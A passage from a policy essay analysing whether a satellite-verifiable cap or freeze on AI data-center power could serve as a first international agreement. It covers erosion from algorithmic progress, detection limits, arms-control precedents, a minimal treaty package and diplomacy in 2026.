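This is closer to a worst case than a forecast. METR measured the capability of only Anthropic's models, which also depends on how much compute Anthropic uses, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Tadepalli argues that growth in research compute accounts for more than half of the acceleration that METR attributed mostly to AI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, offers another explanation. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's acceleration could be the same one-time effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

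*My picture of the present in AI* also gives reasons to expect a smaller effect. It estimates that AI speeds up engineering work 1.6-fold but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2-fold, because engineering is just one part of research and experiments still have to wait for chips. If AI made efficiency grow 20% faster, a = 6 would become 8.6 and the erosion time would fall only from 2.2 years to 1.9.

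A compute cap would slow research by AI systems more than research by humans, because AI systems need chips to run themselves as well as their experiments. A limit on a country's total compute therefore becomes more valuable as research is automated. A per-site cap gains little value, since the AI systems can run at one site and their experiments at another.

### A cap that tightens every year

The obvious remedy for erosion is to lower the cap each year. To hold capability fixed, negotiators would have to divide the cap by a × h annually. Starting from 1 gigawatt, the schedule in megawatts would be:

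| Years after signing | a = 3, h = 1.4 | a = 6, h = 1.4 | Strict treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 238 | 119 | 629 |
| 2 | 57 | 14 | 396 |
| 3 | 13 | 2 | 249 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.2 | 156 |
| Reaches 10 MW after | 3.2 years | 2.2 years | 9.9 years |

These times are the same as before because the formula is the same. The tightening cap's advantage over the fixed one is that it keeps limiting capability until it reaches the detection floor. After that, satellites could no longer reliably find the sites that break the cap.

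Better satellites would add surprisingly little time. Halving the detection floor to 5 megawatts would add about six months at a = 3 and four months at a = 6. A tenfold improvement, to 1 megawatt, would add only 1.6 and 1.1 years, respectively. If the floor were really 50 megawatts, the low end of what the Federation of American Scientists considers reliable, the cap would reach it after 2.1 or 1.4 years. The usual error in estimating a site's power, a factor of 1.4, matters less here because it corresponds to only two or three months of tightening.

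Agreement on this schedule would be very hard to reach. At a = 6, the owner of a 1-gigawatt site would have to shut down 88% of it in the first year and most of the remainder in the second. The owner would also have to remove the cooling equipment each time so that the shutdown could be verified. Because the limit would apply per site, the owner could move the chips to other buildings below the cap unless the agreement also limited the total across sites.

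Governments might find it easier to accept a cap that halved every year. It would reach 10 megawatts after 6.6 years. But effective compute at the largest legal site would still grow by a factor of 2.1 a year if a = 3 and 4.2 a year if a = 6, so the cap would slow progress at the frontier without stopping it.

Negotiators would also dispute the rate, since no satellite can measure *a*. Epoch AI's range for *a* is 2 to 50, so each year the cap would have to fall to 36% of its previous level at the low end, or 1.4% at the high end. Negotiators could tie the rate to openly released models, because anyone can test those and some developers publish their training compute. This would work only while developers kept publishing, and they would have a reason to stop if their own releases tightened the cap.

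Koopmanschap and Barten call the level of compute at which a measure stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They compare monitoring declared sites, tracking new chips, and finding hidden sites. As the compute needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden sites fails first. Monitoring and tracking get more expensive but don't fail at any particular size, because they follow each chip individually. Both require the observed state's cooperation, so an agreement that relied on satellites alone would have to secure that cooperation before the cap fell to the detection floor.

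## A first agreement that needs no inspectors

Monitoring declared sites and tracking chips both require cooperation that rival governments may not give at first. A limit that satellites can check could be a way to start. The argument for it has four premises:

1. States refuse foreign inspectors at first.
2. Satellites can observe a country without its consent.
3. A modest limit gives both sides practice in declaring, observing and complaining.
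4. Stricter limits, with inspectors, follow.

### The premises and the arms-control record

Governments have often refused inspectors, but they have accepted them in some cases. The Soviet Union kept them off its own territory for most of the Cold War, but it had few secrets in Antarctica, and in 1959 it signed the Antarctic Treaty, which lets each party inspect the others' stations. In 2015 Iran accepted intrusive nuclear inspections in return for relief from sanctions. AI data centers are full of secrets, so governments would probably need a strong reason to open them.

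Governments might accept inspectors if they feared AI enough. MIRI expects that they would accept fairly invasive checks if they agreed with it about the danger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes a similar point about the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which even rivals cooperated deeply and quickly. A limit without inspectors is therefore most useful to governments that are worried enough to sign an agreement but not enough to let foreign inspectors in.

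The second premise is the safest. The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, but not the satellites that soon took over the plane's work. Satellites can show only some of what a rival is doing, though. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that a state can learn the broad shape of a rival's activities, such as its investments in computing and power, without the rival's help, but can't reliably learn what the computers are doing.

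There is some evidence that modest limits build habits. The superpowers set up a commission for complaints in 1972, exchanged data in 1979 and admitted inspectors in 1987. But the habits did not last. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* points out that START and New START together lasted decades, but New START broke down in 2023 over Ukraine and expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

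Stricter limits have followed very slowly, if at all. SALT II came seven years after the 1972 freeze, and neither side ratified it. The 1963 test ban left underground tests legal, and the 1996 treaty that would ban them is still not in force. It is also hard to tell how much the early agreements contributed to the later ones. The Soviet Union accepted inspectors under Mikhail Gorbachev, who might have done so without the 1972 freeze.

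### A deadline for the second agreement

The superpowers took 15 years to get from satellites to inspectors. By the estimates of algorithmic and hardware progress above, a 1-gigawatt cap on AI sites would stop being effective in two or three years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, assumes that the size of cluster an agreement has to monitor shrinks threefold each year if research continues. Over 15 years that would be a factor of 14 million, which would reduce a gigawatt to 70 watts. No trend is likely to hold that long, but the parties to an AI agreement clearly can't build up to inspections as slowly as the superpowers did.

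A first agreement could still give engineers time to develop the monitoring devices that inspectors would need, most of which don't exist yet. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the devices Plan A requires would take one to two years. Harack and colleagues think companies could design, build and install some kinds in as little as several months, but expect a full system to take a few years. Much of that work would fit within a two-year freeze if engineers started on the day of signing.

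The agreement would need a way to make the second step happen. In 1972 the United States said it might leave the ABM Treaty if the two sides did not agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years. They did not, but the United States stayed in the treaty until 2002. A firmer method would be to have the AI freeze expire automatically after two years, so that neither side could treat an outdated limit as a permanent solution. But both sides might prepare to build as fast as possible on the day the freeze ended.

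Starting with a weak limit could also waste the time available for a strong one. MIRI argues that governments should halt AI development before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards they would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Supporters of a modest freeze can use the same argument for starting now. But leaders who had just signed a freeze might well feel less pressure to go further.

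### A minimal package

The package below uses only measures that need no foreign inspectors. The numbers are illustrative.

1. Each government lists every data center on its territory with more than 50 megawatts of facility power. It gives the location, the stage of construction, and the number of outdoor cooling units and generators.
2. Nobody starts another data center above that size or adds outdoor cooling to an existing one. Builders may finish halls whose foundations appear in images from an agreed past date.
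3. Governments promise not to interfere with satellites or hide sites, as in 1972 but without the exemption for current building practices. Large cooling equipment has to stay outdoors and uncovered.
4. Each government gives 90 days' notice before anyone clears ground for a large building with a power supply above 50 megawatts, whatever the building is for.
5. A joint commission meets within two weeks of a complaint, and the accused government has 30 days to answer.
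6. The agreement expires after two years.

The notice has to cover every kind of building because a data center looks like a warehouse until its cooling equipment arrives. If a government had announced a warehouse and a row of chillers appeared beside it a year later, the chillers would contradict the announcement, whereas without the notice they would only be suspicious.

The observed state would supply the list and the notices, so the package goes a little beyond remote observation. The freeze would not depend on them, since a new hall in a field is visible whether or not anyone declared it. But without a list, analysts would have to work out which of many thousands of large buildings were already data centers when the agreement was signed.

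| Provision | What outsiders can check | What relies on declarations |
|---|---|---|
| List of sites | Location and outdoor equipment of each listed site | Owner, chips and use |
| Freeze | New halls and new outdoor cooling | What is inside a hall that has no visible cooling |
| No interference or concealment | Jammed satellites, covers over equipment | Whether a cover has an innocent purpose |
| Notice of construction | Ground cleared without notice | What the new building is for |
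| Commission | Whether work stops after a complaint | The accused government's explanation |

A site missing from the list would count against a government only if somebody found it. Harack and colleagues think the main use of satellites and intelligence is to make it harder for a state to get away with an incomplete declaration. An observer would probably notice an undeclared 500-megawatt campus but could easily overlook a 60-megawatt hall.

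The package does not restrict chip replacements, because nobody could check a ban on them from outside. This is a large omission, since new chips in old halls could raise computing capacity by 75%, as the comparison of H100s with the chips at Colossus 2 showed. But under a ban, each side would suspect the other of cheating and have no way to find out, which might damage the agreement more than the extra chips would.

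The commission's deadlines are meant to prevent another Krasnoyarsk, where the Soviet Union took six years to admit a violation, but they can't force anyone to be honest. A government could meet the 30-day deadline by falsely claiming that its new building is a steelworks. The commission would then have to rely on photographs or, if invited, a visit. A voluntary visit would not make the package an inspection regime, but a government that refused to offer one would at least look bad.

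Disputes should be easier to settle under a freeze than under more ambitious plans. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly regulate AI development until 2040, for having no real procedure for deciding what to prohibit. In one episode of the scenario, the two countries' leaders settle a dispute over a new training method by bargaining and threatening each other. A commission overseeing a freeze would have to decide only whether a building exists and what it is for. Those questions can be contentious too, but they don't require two governments to agree on which AI research is dangerous.

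### Whether cheating would pay

The 1970s standard of "adequate verification" comes down to a comparison of times:

- time to detect + time to respond < time until the violation brings a decisive gain

All three times are uncertain for AI, but a rough example is possible. Suppose that one side secretly builds a copy of the first stage of Colossus 2, which took about eight months from land clearing to operation. The other side notices after two months, spends a month in the commission, and then builds a similar site just as quickly:

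- violator's site is ready after 8 months
- rival's site is ready after 2 + 1 + 8 = 11 months
- violator's head start = 3 months

In those three months the violator's 278,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations at a third of their peak speed. That is a lot of computation, but it does not look decisive for either country. Under a freeze the rival would still have all its old data centers, and the secret site would add about 6% to the combined capacity of the five largest known sites, all of which are American. If China were the violator, it would more than triple Huawei's capacity at Horinger but still be far behind the United States. If the United States were the violator, it would slightly extend its lead.

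The freeze passes the test partly because it restrains so little, and a stricter limit would be harder to verify adequately. With the same chips, a hidden 10-megawatt site has 1% of the computing capacity of a legal 1-gigawatt site, but 10% of the capacity of a legal 100-megawatt site. If the cap fell to 10 megawatts, the hidden site would match the largest legal one.

The rival could respond faster if it had prepared. When the United States ratified the 1963 test ban, its military chiefs insisted on staying ready to resume tests in the atmosphere. An AI agreement could similarly let each side keep a few sites with foundations and substations but no data halls. This could cut several months from the response time. It would also help a government that planned to break the agreement, because its own sites would be ready too.

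The largest uncertainty is what counts as a decisive gain. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's developers estimate that a hidden project with 1.5% of existing chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But Plan A would also slow research on algorithms, so a hidden project could gain that advantage much sooner under the minimal package, which would not. Inspectors would not remove the problem entirely, since one of MIRI's researchers guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape even the thorough checks in the draft treaty. The upper figure is about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

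### Images that other countries can buy

In 1972 only the superpowers had satellites good enough to check the freeze, and other countries had to take their word for the results. Today anyone can buy sharp satellite images. Wasil and colleagues cite the Open Nuclear Network, a nongovernmental group that used commercial images to reveal new tunnels and drilling at China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI maps American data centers in a similar way.

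Monitoring known sites would be cheap for a government. Epoch AI's database has 99 of them. Taking one image of each every month would require 1,188 images a year, which at $500 to $3,000 per image would cost between $0.6 million and $3.6 million. Brazil or India could therefore form its own view of whether the United States and China were keeping to a freeze at those sites. Searching a whole country for unknown sites would cost far more.

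In a dispute, commercial satellite images would help a government persuade other countries to join in sanctions. The government may not want to reveal how good its own satellites are, but it can publish a commercial image freely, and doubters can order another from a different company.

Commercial companies still answer to the governments that license them. In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off the images that Ukraine had been getting from Maxar, an American company now called Vantor, through a US government program. Countries outside the agreement would be wise to buy from suppliers in more than one country. Even then, the images would show only buildings and equipment. The Federation of American Scientists presents satellite imagery as independent evidence that can check permits and company statements, but only as one of several methods for future AI agreements.

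### What published proposals rely on

None of the main published proposals relies primarily on remote observation. Wasil and colleagues come closest. They call national technical means "a valuable starting point" because governments have long experience with them, and suggest START-style promises of non-interference and data exchange to make satellites more effective. But they expect verification to require several methods at once, so that each covers the weaknesses of the others.

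*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification, any of which could in principle establish compliance alone. Three use hardware: security features in chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. The paper lists satellite images separately, among "less robust" supplements. This ranking makes sense for the rules it considers, such as a requirement to test a model before releasing it, because no photograph could show whether a company had done the test.

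Harack and colleagues are equally doubtful that satellites could verify rules on computation. They deliberately assume that developers can spread training over several data centers with little loss and that algorithms may improve rapidly. These are the two developments that most weaken a limit on sites. The team concludes that nobody could verify rules on data center computations today, but that five years of serious effort would make verification possible.

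The treaty proposals focus on chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. Remote observation, supply records, informants and short-notice inspections would help find data centers. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrows principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which both rely on inspectors.

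Plan A, set out in AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, would have the United States and China control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centers that each side could audit. Its developers expect to find 98.5% of existing chips, partly because the largest sites are hard to hide and partly because companies such as Nvidia have sales records. In the discussion of the scenario, one participant prefers a variant that would mainly restrict the supply of computing and let research on algorithms continue, and thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. This variant is more like a construction freeze, but someone would still have to count the chips to limit their total supply.

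A brief from the United Nations (2025) also favors computing hardware as a basis for verification, because it is measurable and few companies have much of it. Satellites can't make the measurements it suggests, which include operations per second, memory and the connections between devices.

MIRI's draft is the most compatible with a first agreement of this kind. It includes a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures, partly because arms control has developed in stages. A list of large sites and notice of construction would fit well in the first stage, while a freeze would probably come later.

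Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule but gives it no reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and relative power change. He adds that even "trustless" verification requires trust in declarations, inspectors, equipment and the rules for weighing evidence. The minimal package removes the need to trust inspectors and equipment. It does not address his first objection, which is more serious, and the short life of the Iran deal suggests that he is right to raise it.

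*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether China would want an agreement. The critic puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months, notes that China leads in electricity, batteries and robots, and doubts that a confident rising power would accept an extremely invasive deal to avoid falling behind. One of the scenario's developers replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. A freeze checked by satellite would demand less of China than Plan A, but unlike Plan A, it would not let China find out what American companies were training.

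### Diplomacy in December 2026

None of the main diplomatic proposals of 2026 includes a limit on data centers or their power. The idea appears mostly in domestic politics, as in the Sanders bill and the local moratoria.

In late July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The more than 1,200 signers included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi stresses that they wanted these tools ready for later and did not ask for a slowdown now. Satellite monitoring could be one such tool, but the request does not specify a limit.

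*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for a slowdown so that work on preventing risks could keep up with the models. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), turns this into principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. All of these measures depend on access to the companies, so they would be nearly the opposite of a limit that outsiders can check.

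Other executives disagree with Amodei. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed. It also reports that a group of executives brought together by Donald Trump signed an agreement in September focused mainly on self-regulation.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has said the most about verification. In September he warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). On November 23, at a summit in Barbados, he urged governments to spend no more than a year developing a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight (The Express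 Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

Guterres was talking about the risks of AI systems, not the size of data centers. A year is quick for diplomacy, but the site needed for a given capability would shrink by a factor of four to eight in that time, by the estimates used for the erosion formula. The Barbados summit also showed a possible source of opposition to a freeze. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants wanted to give more countries access to computing power through shared regional pools of chips. Countries with few data centers might see a ban on new large ones as a way to keep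 them behind, unless it exempted such pools or set its threshold high enough to allow them.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, is weaker. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed.

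China's government does not appear to have publicly proposed or endorsed limits of this kind on data centers. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* quotes Xi Jinping as urging the country to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, and notes that Chinese policy treats AI as an area of international competition and a source of economic growth. This suggests that China would first ask what a freeze would do to its economy. It doesn't rule out an agreement, since the Soviet Union was also competing hard in 1972.

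The most likely place to raise the idea is the AI dialogue between the two governments. Before its September session, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both sides to use the dialogue to define urgent safety concerns and share research. The Institute for Progress, another American think tank, recommends using it to prepare verification measures. Neither recommendation mentions a freeze or a cap. A list of large sites would be an easy first item, because Epoch AI has already published much of the American half.
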